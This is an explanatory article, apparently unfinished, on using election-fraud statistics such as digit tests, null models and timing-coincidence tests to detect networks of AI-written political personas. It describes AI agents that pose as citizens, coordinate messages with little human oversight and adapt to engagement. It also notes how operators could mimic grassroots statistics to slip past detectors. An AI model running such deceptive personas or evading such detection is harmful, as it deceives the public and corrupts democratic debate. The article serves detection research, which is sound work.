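# Using election-fraud statistics to detect coordinated AI-generated political accounts

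## What election fraud tests look for, and what a network of AI personas is

Election forensics uses statistics to look for signs of manipulation in published election results. Analysts search the official figures from hundreds or thousands of polling stations for patterns that honest voting would be unlikely to produce. They don't need witnesses or access to the ballots. A newer kind of political fakery takes place on social media, where one person or organisation can use a large language model (an AI system that writes text) to run many accounts that pose as unconnected citizens. Some of the reasoning behind election tests applies almost unchanged to finding these accounts, but some of it depends on features that only elections have.

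### What a precinct return contains

Election fraud tests use precinct returns, the counts that officials report for each polling station. A full return gives the number of registered voters, ballots cast, votes for each party and invalid ballots. Hicken and Mebane (2017), in *A Guide to Election Forensics*, a handbook produced with the US aid agency USAID, describe this level of detail as the ideal, if possible for each ballot box, and warn that a national summary is of little use. Many published files contain less. Lacasa and Fernández-Gracia (2018), in *Election Forensics*, a short survey of the methods, print a sample of Spain's 2015 results that lists the constituency, municipality, party and vote count, such as 1,170 votes for the conservative PP in A Baña. An analyst can study the digits of those counts but cannot calculate turnout, because the sample does not include the number of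 registered voters.

Two ratios do most of the work. Turnout is ballots cast divided by registered voters, and vote share is one party's votes divided by all valid votes. The two classic ways of tampering with a count move these ratios differently. Ballot stuffing adds votes that no voter cast, which raises both turnout and the favoured party's share. Vote switching moves recorded votes from one party to another and leaves turnout where it was. An invented precinct with two parties and no invalid ballots shows the difference:

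| | Honest count | 100 ballots stuffed for A | 100 votes switched from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered voters | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ballots cast | 600 | 700 | 600 |
| Votes for A | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| Votes for B | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| Turnout | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| A's vote share | 50% | 57% | 67% |

Nothing in the second or third column is suspicious by itself, because many honest precincts have 70% turnout or give one party two thirds of the vote. Any evidence of fraud would come from the pattern across several hundred precincts.

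### How an anomaly test works

An anomaly test flags data that differ greatly from what honest, independent behaviour would produce. The analyst first describes that behaviour explicitly in a null model, then measures how far the real data depart from it, and finally works out how often chance alone would produce a departure at least that large if the null model were true.

In an invented country with 500 precincts, an analyst checks the last digit of one party's vote count in each precinct. People who make up figures tend to favour round ones, so the analyst looks for too many counts ending in 0 or 5. In honest counts that are not too small, all ten last digits should be about equally common. The null model therefore predicts about 100 counts ending in 0 or 5, with a standard deviation of about 9. The analyst finds 130. Chance would produce a total that high in fewer than one in a thousand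 honest elections, so the test flags the result.

In any test for fraud or fake accounts, the analyst has to decide in advance how large a departure to flag. A higher threshold flags fewer honest cases but misses more manipulation. An honest precinct, account or group that a test flags is a false positive, and the probability that a test flags real manipulation is its power. Suppose a test flags a country when at least 116 of its 500 precinct counts end in 0 or 5. About 4 in every 100 honest countries would be flagged by chance. If officials invented the counts in 100 precincts, and half of the invented counts end in 0 or 5, the expected total rises to 130 and the test catches the fraud about 94 times in 100. If they invented only 50, the expected total is 115 and the test misses the fraud slightly more than half the time. Raising the threshold to 125 cuts false positives to fewer than 1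 in 200 honest countries, but the test then catches the smaller fraud only about 15 times in 100.

When the null model describes a whole distribution, the usual measure of departure is Pearson's chi-square statistic. For last digits it reads

$$\chi^2 = N \sum_{d=0}^{9} \frac{[P_{\text{obs}}(d) - P_{\text{null}}(d)]^2}{P_{\text{null}}(d)}$$

where N is the number of counts, P_obs(d) is the observed share of counts ending in digit d, and P_null(d) is the share that the null model predicts, here one tenth. With ten possible digits, chance pushes the statistic above 16.9 about 5% of the time. Lacasa and Fernández-Gracia mention a known defect: in large samples the test rejects the null model too readily. N multiplies the whole sum, so a trivial departure becomes "significant" once there are enough data. That is an occasional nuisance with a few thousand precincts and a constant one with millions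 of posts.

Some methods instead start from a particular kind of manipulation, as Hicken and Mebane explain. The analyst works out how that manipulation would change the returns, then checks whether the data fit that pattern better than the one expected from an honest election. Such a method can be more sensitive to the kind of fraud it assumes, but it may miss other kinds.

### An anomaly, a fraud and an audit

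A result that is improbable under the null model is evidence against that model, but it does not establish fraud, because the model can be wrong for innocent reasons. Careless administration can distort a count, and so can ordinary politics. For example, some voters act strategically, voting for a second choice because their favourite has no hope of winning. Hicken and Mebane report extensive evidence that this sort of behaviour shifts the second digits of precinct counts, one of the places analysts check for fraud. Some of their model-based fraud estimates also vary with measures of strategic behaviour. They regard distinguishing strategic behaviour from fraud as the most important challenge in the field.

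Local knowledge does not always show whether a flagged result is fraudulent. If flagged precincts cluster in a party leader's home region, the leader may be popular there, or the party's people may have had the easiest access to ballot boxes there. A test that flags nothing does not rule out fraud either, because each test detects only certain kinds. Hicken and Mebane give more weight to a result when several different tests agree, which is sensible as long as the same innocent cause is not affecting all of them.

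An election audit checks whether the reported result agrees with physical records such as paper ballots, signed voter lists and tally sheets. If the box holds 600 ballots and the return lists 700, the return is wrong, and auditors don't need a null model to show it. An anomaly test uses only the reported numbers, but it can cover every precinct, including those that observers could not enter, and its results can help auditors decide where to look first. On social media, the visible behaviour of accounts corresponds to the return, and the login, device and payment data that platforms and operators hold are the closest equivalent to the ballot box.

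### From bots to AI personas

An AI persona is an account that presents itself as a person but uses a language model to write its posts. The operator is the person or organisation that runs a network of these personas. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the broader term for accounts acting together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, enforces a narrower definition that requires a strategic goal of manipulating public debate and a central role for fake accounts.

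Fake accounts are much older than language models. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) dates the first research specifically on detecting them to January 2010. Until about 2011, most bots had thin profiles and few connections, and they posted the same messages repeatedly. A second wave had fuller profiles and followed one another to look popular, which made their networks easy to trace. From 2016, researchers described a third wave of bots with stolen names and photographs, real followers, and a few malicious messages scattered among many harmless ones. In one experiment Cresci cites, technically experienced users recognised older bots 91% of the time and newer ones 24% of the time. Platforms had removed 60% of the older bots and 5% of the newer ones.

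From 2012–13, several research teams switched from checking whether a single account looked like a bot to checking whether a group of accounts behaved as if one operator controlled them. This brought bot detection much closer to election forensics, which had always looked for patterns across many units.

Operators who wanted better conversation than bots could manage hired people to post under false names, in operations known as troll farms. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on simulating influence campaigns, describes troll farms' output as more plausible than a bot's but expensive, slow and hard to scale. The best-known example is Russia's Internet Research Agency. During its 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and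 colleagues, 2026) uses the case to illustrate the limits of human labour. The evidence is rather indirect, since a campaign can reach few people for many reasons, and the paper adds that the agency also wanted to sow distrust.

Language models were first used to help run operations of these older types. In July 2024 the US Justice Department (2024) announced a search of 968 accounts that Russian actors had used in what it called an AI-enhanced bot farm. In many current campaigns, according to *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026), a model writes in bulk and people select, edit and post the text. By September 2026 the New York Times had reported, in a story reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), that AI agents (programs that operate software and complete tasks on their own) had opened networks of fake accounts and coordinated their messages with minimal human interaction,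 though the campaigns were still crude.

### What makes a network a swarm

The fullest definition of where this is heading comes from Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, who wrote in the journal *Science*. A malicious AI swarm, in their account, is a set of AI-controlled agents that

1. keeps persistent identities and memory,
2. coordinates toward shared objectives while varying tone and content,
3. adapts in real time to engagement, platform cues and human responses,
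4. operates with minimal human oversight, and
5. can deploy across platforms.

Each of these properties removes a clue that earlier detectors relied on. Copy-and-paste bots can be caught because they repeat text, and the second property removes that repetition. Those bots also tend to have no posting history, whereas a persona with memory can build up months of consistent small talk. A troll farm's size is limited by its payroll, since it has to pay someone for every hour of conversation, but a swarm's size depends mainly on computing power and how many accounts the operator can obtain. Swarms also adapt in real time instead of following the rigid scripts and manual schedules of older campaigns. When an operation is spread over four platforms, only part of it is visible on each one.

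*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on risks in Africa with some of the same authors, finds no clear evidence so far of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. It ranks AI-enabled operations on four levels. At the lowest, people use a model to write, translate or vary messages. At the second, many synthetic personas with distinct identities push aligned content under substantial human direction. At the third, agents have less supervision and change their messages and targets in response to engagement. At the fourth, which is speculative, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. Neither a large volume of AI-written political text nor a set of accounts reposting central messages on a schedule is a swarm by this standard.

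The agents in the Times report handled every stage of a campaign, which suggests they belong above the second rung, but the report does not establish how well they adapted. The exact rung is less important for detection, because even a network on the second rung has many accounts, varied text and a shared purpose. Someone reading one post at a time would miss that combination.

### Where the analogy holds and where it is weakest

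Ballot stuffing and persona networks both fake independent decisions by large numbers of people, to vote in one case and to speak in the other. A single fake ballot or account can look exactly like a real one, but election forensics has never depended on recognising individual fake ballots.

Posts by language models are also hard to identify one at a time. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites accuracy of 50 to 52% for people trying to recognise AI-written text, where guessing would give 50%. The same paper reports simulated debates in which adding 80 opposing AI agents raised the proportion of participants against the proposition by 12.5% on abortion and by 33.2% on capitalism. Individual messages looked organic, and the coordination was visible only in the totals. Because the participants were simulated, the figures are weak evidence of how far real opinion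 would move, but they illustrate why an analyst would want a test that works on aggregates. Olejnik and colleagues, who approach the problem from the defender's side, also argue for studying collective behaviour across accounts and over time.

Platforms already use this reasoning. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues note that methods for detecting coordinated inauthentic behaviour generally look for activity so similar across accounts that it is unlikely to be independent. These methods take independent activity as the null model and measure departures from it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also expect operators to adapt by imitating the statistics of real grassroots movements. Election forensics could add specific tests and a long-running debate about when each one gives misleading results.

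It is less safe to assume that people act independently online than at a polling station. Voters influence one another too, but they mark their ballots alone, while people on social media copy, reply and organise in public, often in sudden bursts. Cresci lists highly coordinated groups of people among the unsolved problems of bot detection, because they can look automated.

The main weakness of the analogy is that a platform has no voter roll. An election has a fixed list of people who may take part, each of them may vote once, and the list is closed before the count. The list supplies the denominator for turnout and limits the number of valid ballots, so a precinct with 1,000 registered voters cannot legitimately return 1,200. On a platform, one person may hold several accounts and post any number of times, new accounts may join in the middle of an argument, and nobody records who could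 have spoken but stayed silent. Tests on the digits of counts or the similarity between accounts can run without a roll, but a turnout test requires the analyst to find a substitute for the missing denominator.

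## Choosing what to count and what counts as normal

In election data, officials have already defined each precinct, who belongs to it and when voting ended. Nobody publishes comparable data for a political argument on social media, so an analyst has to build it from accounts and posts before running any test. Each substitute for an official definition lacks something that the election version of a test relies on.

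| Part of the return | Online substitute | What the substitution loses |
|---|---|---|
| Precinct | One account, with its posts as the ballots | A precinct pools hundreds of people who decide separately. An account's posts usually come from one author or one program. |
| Precinct | A community, such as a group or the users of a hashtag | People choose their communities, belong to several at once and persuade one another inside them. The analyst draws the boundary. |
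| Precinct | All accounts created on one date | The accounts share no place or population, and those that the platform has removed are missing. |
| Precinct | One hour of activity | The same accounts turn up hour after hour, and the normal level changes through the day. |
| Voter roll | Accounts active in a chosen period | Silent readers are missing, one person may appear several times, and the personas are on the list too. |
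| Turnout | Share of active accounts that post on an issue | The figure depends on the definition of "active". It can never exceed 100%, so no impossible value gives a fake away. |
| Vote share | Share of those accounts that take one side | Someone has to infer each account's side from its text, and some accounts are ironic, undecided or inconsistent. |

Researchers already use some of these units. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of coordinated Chinese-language accounts in Japanese-language X, compares the accounts' creation dates and how their posts are spread over the hours of the day. The substitutes for turnout and vote share are more speculative, because an election file gives official numbers for both, while an analyst of online accounts must judge who was active and which side each account took.

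The definition of "active" can greatly change the population being studied. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses nine datasets that combine accounts a platform had attributed to information operations with control accounts that posted on related topics. It keeps only accounts with at least ten relevant posts and at least ten different shared items, such as links or hashtags. About half of the 9,800 campaign accounts passed this filter, but fewer than 4% of the 142,000 controls did, so campaign accounts rose from 6% of the data to about half. The filter is reasonable, since two accounts with three posts each offer little to compare, but a "turnout" figure calculated from the remaining accounts would describe a very unrepresentative group. Filters also discard some of the accounts an analyst is looking for. *Detecting Coordinated Activities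 Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) applies a similar minimum of ten actions and counts the coordinated accounts lost this way as misses.

The analyst must also decide how much weight to give each unit. The charts in *Proof that Russia’s 2026 State Duma elections were the dirtiest parliamentary elections* (2026), an analysis by the Russian news outlet Meduza, show each of 82,124 precincts as a dot of the same size. Equal weighting is less suitable for accounts, because one account may post 500 times a month and another once. Counting posts instead of accounts gives most of the weight to the most active accounts.

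### Why ordinary activity is hard to describe

Elections have at least one very simple null model. *Physical Review Letters* published the paper behind it in 2025, and a set of slides, *Quantifying Electoral Malpractice via the Biased Random Voting Model*, explains it. The model gives each candidate a random weight between 0 and 1, scales the weights so that they add up to 1, and treats them as the probabilities that a voter picks each candidate. The winner's lead over the runner-up, as a share of all votes, then follows a curve that depends only on the number of candidates. For three candidates and a lead of μ, the curve is

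$$P(\mu) = \frac{5 + 2\mu - 7\mu^2}{\left(1 + 3\mu + 2\mu^2\right)^2}$$

which implies that about 39% of three-way contests should end with a lead below 10% of the vote. Nobody has to fit the formula to a particular country, and researchers have checked it against results from 34 of them. Fraud can widen the leads, but so can biased media or an uneven playing field.

Online activity is much less regular, partly because it is extremely unequal. In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, a study of campaigns whose participants pose as ordinary citizens, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) warn that a random sample of Twitter accounts contains many that barely post. Averages also vary widely between datasets. Accounts in the two datasets of *Who's in the Gang?* (2020) posted an average of 0.31 and 3.12 tweets a day. These differences matter because busy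 accounts overlap by chance. Silva and colleagues calculate that two unconnected accounts with ten hashtag uses each typically have a similarity of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, rising to above 0.9 with 500 uses each.

People also post at certain times of day. Schoch and colleagues found that ordinary users were more active in the evening, while campaign accounts posted mostly in office hours and slowed down on days off. They attribute this to hired staff working shifts, so the contrast may not carry over to software that can post at any hour. Individual users tend to post in bursts separated by long gaps, and *Domain-based Latent Personal Analysis and its use for impersonation detection* (2020) therefore treats very steady activity as suspicious. One way to measure an account's daily spread, which *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* uses, is entropy:

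$$H = -\sum_{h=0}^{23} p_h \log_2 p_h$$

Here p_h is the share of the account's posts that fall in hour h. Posting equally often in all 24 hours gives the maximum, 4.58 bits, and posting equally often in only eight hours gives 3 bits.

News disrupts normal posting patterns, however well they have been measured. When the coordinated accounts in that study surged in November 2024, general Chinese-language accounts did too, so a test that looked only for sudden increases would have flagged both. As *Who's in the Gang?* points out, a burst of posts may be a genuine discussion or an attempt to push a topic up the trending list.

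Finally, unlike voters in a booth, users copy one another in public. When Schoch and colleagues linked accounts just because one had retweeted another, they got more false positives than with their other measures. A grassroots movement produces many of these links because people pass on messages from their friends.

### Two accounts and five coincidences

A small invented case shows how much depends on the description of normal behaviour. Two accounts each post 20 times a day, and on one day they post in the same two-minute slot five times. The simplest null model uses flat rates: each post is equally likely to fall in any of the day's 720 slots. There are 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of posts, and each pair has a 1 in 720 chance of coinciding, so the expected number of coincidences is

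$$\lambda = \frac{20 \times 20}{720} \approx 0.56$$

Counts of rare coincidences roughly follow a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of five or more as

$$P(X \ge 5) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!} \approx 0.0003$$

That is about one day in 3,600, and an analyst might well conclude that somebody runs both accounts.

Now suppose that both account holders post only during the same eight hours. Their posts have 240 slots to fall in, the expected number of coincidences rises to 1.67, and the probability of five or more becomes about 0.0275, or one day in 36. The same data look about 100 times less surprising. (If each account can post only once per slot, the exact probabilities are about 0.0001 and 0.016, and the gap is at least as wide.)

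Shared news makes coincidences even less surprising. If a minister resigns and each account writes half of its posts in the next hour, the expected number of coincidences is about 3.8, and two unrelated accounts would reach five roughly one time in three. Assuming flat rates can also make a suspicious pair look more innocent than it should. If the two accounts' eight-hour days overlap by only two hours, the expected number is 0.42 and the probability of reaching five is about 0.00007, a quarter of the flat-rate figure.

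### Better descriptions of independence

All these cases follow one rule. If a_s and b_s are the numbers of posts expected from the two accounts in slot s, the expected number of coincidences is

$$\lambda = \sum_s a_s b_s$$

A null model matched to each account's daily rhythm estimates a_s and b_s from that account's own history. This removes the false alarms caused by shared waking hours, but it requires a long history, and a new account's 40 posts are too few to estimate a reliable rate for each of 24 hours. It can also hide coordination, because if two personas have always run on the same operator's schedule, the model treats that schedule as normal for them.

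The analyst can estimate the probability without a formula by shuffling timestamps. This means pooling the times of all posts, reassigning them to the accounts at random so that each keeps its number of posts, and counting the coincidences again. After thousands of shuffles, the share with at least five coincidences estimates the probability. Because the pool contains the actual surge after the minister's resignation, the shuffled accounts surge too. But shuffling erases each account's schedule, so two nurses who both post at four in the morning after a shift look connected. Swapping timestamps only within the same hour of the same day fixes this by preserving each account's hourly totals. However, the test can then no longer detect an operator who makes 50 personas post between nine and ten, since every shuffled version contains the same crowded hour.

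Silva and colleagues shuffle what accounts share instead of when they post. They list each time an account used an item, with one column for accounts and one for items, then shuffle only the item column. This randomizes which accounts used which items but preserves each account's level of activity and each item's popularity. The full procedure is too slow for their data, so they approximate it with 100,000 random draws for each combination of activity levels. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had nearly the same similarity, about 0.74. Chance would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the busier pair.

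Silva and colleagues' null model leaves out timing, topics and communities, so fans of the same football club may still look coordinated. They also note that they measure popularity from data that may include the coordinated accounts. If 300 personas push one link, that link counts as popular, the shuffled accounts share it often, and the personas' overlap looks more ordinary than it is.

Running the same test on suspect accounts and a matched group of ordinary users requires fewer assumptions about how people behave. Schoch and colleagues paired each campaign account with a similarly active user from the targeted country. They also compared the campaign accounts with a group that was harder to tell apart from them, users who had posted with the campaign's hashtags in the same period. Earlier researchers had used academics and members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament, whose staff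 often run their accounts. A detector can easily separate those groups from a troll farm and still be of little use in a real political argument.

Schoch and colleagues linked accounts that posted or reposted the same message within a minute of each other. In the Internet Research Agency's US campaign, this method linked more than 80% of the campaign's accounts and about 1% of the matched users. They also tested a genuine German campaign for Covid vaccination, whose participants coordinated openly, and found about as little synchronised posting as among random users. One campaign cannot represent all grassroots politics, but it is a harder test than a random sample. The main drawback of matching is that the analyst must already have suspects. It works well for checking a suspected network but less well for searching a whole platform, where the "ordinary" group may also contain undiscovered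 personas.

Flat rates are useful mainly as a rough first look. For timing data, a shuffle within short periods is usually the safer default, and a matched group is a good second check because it can expose innocent habits that the shuffle missed. Both improve on flat rates but reduce the test's power, because an operator could also have created any regularity that the null model accepts as normal. With any of these methods, the results still aren't ready to use across a whole platform, because comparing millions of pairs will turn up very rare coincidences by chance.

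Election analysts disagree about baselines too. According to Meduza, people can identify an anomaly only if they agree on what normal voting looks like. After Russia's parliamentary election in September 2026, Shukshin (2026), in *Here's How We Know Russia's Elections Were Fixed*, reported estimates of between 9 million and 18 million false votes for the ruling party, United Russia. He attributed the wide range to incomplete data and differing methods. The estimates leave little doubt that something was wrong, but their spread shows how unreliable any single figure is.

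### When the data arrive in one heap

A null model is no use if the published data are too coarse. After Russia's 2021 parliamentary election, the physicist Sergey Shpilkin used figures from 97,000 polling stations to estimate United Russia's real support at 31–33%, compared with an official result of nearly 50%. Moscow and six other places also used electronic voting, but the authorities released only party totals and one turnout figure for it. Shpilkin wrote that a million votes lumped together were impossible to investigate, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster.

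The tests illustrate his objection. The last-digit test described earlier compared 500 precinct counts, but a national total is only one count. A chart of turnout against vote share needs many precincts to show a trend, and a pooled result gives it a single point. Adding up the votes removes the variation between precincts, where evidence of ballot stuffing would appear.

The gap was still there in 2026. In *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated*, Khairutdinov (2026) had to leave out Moscow, where about 80% of votes were electronic and were reported without a breakdown by polling station, as well as the electronic votes in 32 other regions. His estimate of 18.4 million false votes therefore covers only paper ballots and doesn't show whether the electronic vote was more or less fraudulent.

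Counting a different unit sometimes makes part of the analysis possible again. Smolyakova writes in *Why Russia's Electronic Voting System Threatens Electoral Integrity Worldwide* that analysts could still track how many electronic ballots the system issued each minute. In the 2024 presidential election, issuance jumped at 9:30 a.m. Moscow time in every Russian time zone. She considers a central injection of votes the only plausible explanation. That seems too strong, because a nationwide reminder or the end of a technical fault could also produce a simultaneous jump. But the pattern rules out the explanation that voters were following their local morning routines.

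Analysts also found that the official 2024 protocols listed 211,300 more electronic voters than the database open to observers. In Kamchatka, the protocols listed 44,042 and the database 5,125. One observer suggested a technical glitch. Comparing two records of the same vote is closer to an audit than to an anomaly test.

Coarse data cause the same trouble on social media. Suppose a platform rounds the two accounts' timestamps to the hour. If both accounts post evenly over the same eight hours, about 50 pairs of posts will fall in the same hour by chance, give or take 7. The five coincidences were only about three more than expected, which is too small a difference to detect against that variation. If the platform supplies only daily totals, the analyst sees just that each account posted 20 times.

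### What platforms let researchers see

Outside researchers lost two important data sources just before AI personas became a serious concern. In 2023, Twitter, now X, ended free academic use of its API, an interface through which software can request data in bulk (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A year later, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to track public posts.

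In Europe, by contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to data. These are platforms that at least 10% of the EU population visits each month, including X, TikTok and Meta's services. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that breaches can bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and that the European Commission added Reddit to the list of these platforms in August 2026. The risks that the act covers include effects on elections and public debate, so research on persona networks fits its purpose.

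The duty to researchers comes from Article 40, which gives them two ways to get data, as the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. They can ask a platform directly for public data, or apply through a national regulator for vetted access to data that isn't public. Public data should be enough for most tests on timing and shared content, but login and device records could come only through vetted access.

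How much detail researchers will get is less certain. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that the act never defines "data", and argues that platforms use this to narrow the term to aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Aggregation protects users' privacy, but it can also leave researchers with a heap like Shpilkin's. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which reports on a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller, describes Article 40 as helpful but imperfect.

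Enforcement has moved furthest against X. The Commission fined the company in December 2025 for breaching the Digital Services Act, and in July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that under the plan, eligible researchers get public data for free, X screens their applications faster, and its terms no longer forbid them to collect public data with their own software. X has six months, until January 2027, to carry this out. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weak audit measures. The fine is still in dispute, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States is joining Elon Musk's attempt to overturn it. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok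 both made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data.

An analyst who applies for data should ask for individual accounts with their creation dates, exact timestamps, and the posts of accounts the platform has removed. Without the removed accounts, the sample misses the most obvious networks. Silva and colleagues say that platform secrecy makes data on past and current operations extremely difficult to obtain. Researchers therefore often test their methods on old data. The Twitter releases that Schoch and colleagues used end in February 2021, so good results against those campaigns are weak evidence that the methods would detect networks whose posts come from today's language models.

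## Digit tests on counts and timestamps

The simplest election-fraud tests check only the first, second or last digits of vote counts, so researchers can run similar tests on the counts and timestamps that platforms release to them. They have tried the first-digit test on social media accounts several times, with mixed results. Tests on the minutes and seconds at which accounts post are closely related to the last-digit test.

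### First digits and Benford's law

In many collections of numbers, far more begin with 1 than with 9. Benford's law gives the expected share for each first digit d:

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Benford's law predicts that 30.1% of the numbers will begin with 1, 17.6% with 2, and so on down to 4.6% with 9. Growth at a steady rate shows why. An investment of $100 that doubles every year takes twelve months to get from $100 to $200, but less than two months to get from $900 to $1,000. It then takes another twelve months to reach $2,000. As the investment grows from $100 to $1,000, its first digit is 1 for 30.1% of the time.

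Numbers can follow Benford's law without growing steadily. More generally, the law describes numbers spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as the distance from 100 to 1,000, as the blog post *Benford's Law and election outcomes* (2006) explains. In practice, the numbers should range over several powers of ten, with no limit or rule that bunches them together. Follower counts are good candidates because some accounts have a dozen followers and others have millions, but adults' heights in centimetres are unsuitable because nearly all of them begin with 1.

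Suppose an analyst collects 100 follower counts and finds that all nine first digits are equally common, at about 11 each. The chi-square statistic introduced earlier compares them with Benford's law:

| First digit | Expected | Observed | Contribution to chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1 | 11.1 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 11.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 11.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 11.1 | 1.3 |
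| 6 | 6.7 | 11.1 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 5.8 | 11.1 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 5.1 | 11.1 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 4.6 | 11.1 | 9.3 |

The statistic is about 40. With nine possible digits, it exceeds 15.5 by chance only 5% of the time, so the test easily flags these accounts. The same pattern in 25 follower counts would give a statistic of about 10, and the test would miss it.

### Second digits and the dispute over elections

First digits are of little use for vote counts, because officials tend to draw precincts of similar size. If about 1,000 people vote in every precinct and two candidates are nearly level, most counts will begin with 4 or 5, however honest the election. Walter Mebane, co-author of the handbook on election forensics described earlier, proposed looking at the second digit instead. Benford's law predicts its distribution too:

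$$P_2(d) = \log_{10} \prod_{k=1}^{9} \frac{10k + d + 1}{10k + d}$$

Under Benford's law, zero should be the most common second digit, at 12.0%, and 9 the least common, at 8.5%. The average second digit is 4.187, compared with 4.5 if all ten digits were equally common. Because these differences are so small, an analyst needs about 34 times as many counts as in the first-digit test to distinguish Benford's law from equally common digits just as reliably.

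Mebane's early results were mixed. According to the abstract of his 2006 paper, reprinted in *Benford's Law and election outcomes*, the method seemed to work for precinct counts but not for counts from individual voting machines, at least under some ways of assigning voters to machines. In a later chapter on American presidential elections, he reported that the test flagged some notorious places but not Florida in 2000, where known problems had affected many votes.

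Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011) objected in *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud* that nobody had a theory of why honest votes should follow the law or why fraud should disturb it. They then simulated two-candidate elections in which people voted for the candidate closer to their own views, and made fraudulent versions by moving an average of 15% of the loser's votes to the winner. They set the test's threshold so that, if honest votes followed the law, it would flag only 1% of honest results. When districts varied in size, the test flagged 34% of the honest results and 40% of the fraudulent ones, so a flag barely helps to tell the two apart.

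Real elections gave similar results. Ukraine's Supreme Court annulled the presidential runoff of November 2004 because of massive fraud, and a closely observed rerun followed in December. The average second digit of the turnout figures was 4.22 in November and 4.39 in December. November's average was closer to the expected 4.187, so the test wrongly suggested fraud in December. In the Donetsk region in 2007, officials moved between 100,000 and 160,000 votes from the Party of Regions to the Socialists. These votes made up as much as 80% of the Socialists' total but no more than a tenth of the other party's. Yet the Socialists' average second digit was 4.08, much closer to 4.187 than the Party of Regions' 3.66.

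Mebane replied in the same journal with *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"* (2011). He conceded that a second-digit average other than 4.187 is not evidence of fraud. Presidential votes in Los Angeles had departed strongly from the law in 2000 and 2004, and no reasonable person believed that massive fraud had gone unnoticed there. He suggested that the expected digits depend on the political situation, including how many people vote strategically, and that analysts should compare a result with the expectation for that kind of election. He also objected that Deckert and colleagues had used units much larger than precincts, including Ukrainian counties, and that their simulations relied on normal distributions, whose second digits generally don't follow Benford's law, so the test was bound to do badly.

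The complaint about size is fair for the 2004 figures, but it doesn't make the test reliable. The Donetsk data came from precincts, and in the simulations with varied districts averaging about 1,000 voters, a realistic precinct size, the test flagged 26 of 70 honest results and 31 of 70 fraudulent ones. The objection to normal distributions is stronger, because real counts might behave differently.

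Mack (2016) avoided part of that problem in her doctoral dissertation, *The Fingerprints of Fraud*, by basing her simulations on the results of Canada's 2008 election, which nobody had accused of being rigged. She added several kinds of artificial fraud and found that the second-digit test could detect only very specific ones. She also ran digit tests on presidential elections in France, Finland and Russia, and concluded that a significant result doesn't necessarily mean manipulation. This is a poor record for a test that analysts might apply to accounts, where they usually know even less about what honest behaviour looks like.

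### Last digits and invented numbers

The last-digit test has a better theoretical basis. Whether a precinct reports 412 votes or 417 depends on small accidents, such as a few voters being ill that day, so every last digit is about equally likely. Beber and Scacco (2012), in *What the Numbers Say*, proved that this holds for a very wide range of distributions. The counts must be spread out enough, with a standard deviation of at least 10 as a rule of thumb, and not too many of them can have only one or two digits.

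An official who makes up a vote count has to make its digits look random, and people are bad at that. In one of the experiments that Beber and Scacco review, 458 students each wrote down 25 digits in an order they thought was random. About 70% never wrote the same digit twice in a row, although only 8% of truly random sequences would have no such repeats. People also favour small digits such as 1, 2 and 3, and pairs of neighbouring digits such as 2 and 3. In other experiments, these habits persisted even when people were paid to randomise well or had been trained in statistics.

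Beber and Scacco first tried the test on Sweden's 2002 parliamentary election, where nobody suspected fraud. Across 5,976 wards, the last digits were about equally common. They then examined handwritten return sheets from Plateau state in Nigeria's 2003 presidential election, which observers had criticised for widespread fraud. Far too many counts ended in 0. In the counts of total votes cast, last digits this uneven would occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 honest elections.

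Beber and Scacco suggest that officials chose a round total first and then invented party votes to match. If tired officials had simply rounded the real totals, the party votes would often have failed to add up to the reported total, but sheets with suspicious digits had no more addition errors than the others. Once Beber and Scacco excluded counts ending in 0, the remaining digits no longer differed significantly from chance, and the predicted shortage of repeated digits did not appear. The Nigerian sheets therefore support the more specific predictions from the laboratory less well than the simple idea that people who invent numbers favor round ones. Mebane mentions a similar pattern in Russia, where too many precinct counts ended in 0 or 5 and turnout figures peaked at round percentages.

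In a laboratory experiment, Mack asked people to manipulate election returns by hand. They used many different strategies, and both the strategy and the amount of manipulation affected whether the last-digit test detected it.

The test is also of limited use online because it detects only numbers that somebody made up while writing the return. If party workers stuff 100 extra ballots into a box and officials count the contents correctly, the last digit will look normal. Beber and Scacco add in a footnote that the test works only if officials invented the numbers without using an algorithm to generate them.

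### Trials on social media accounts

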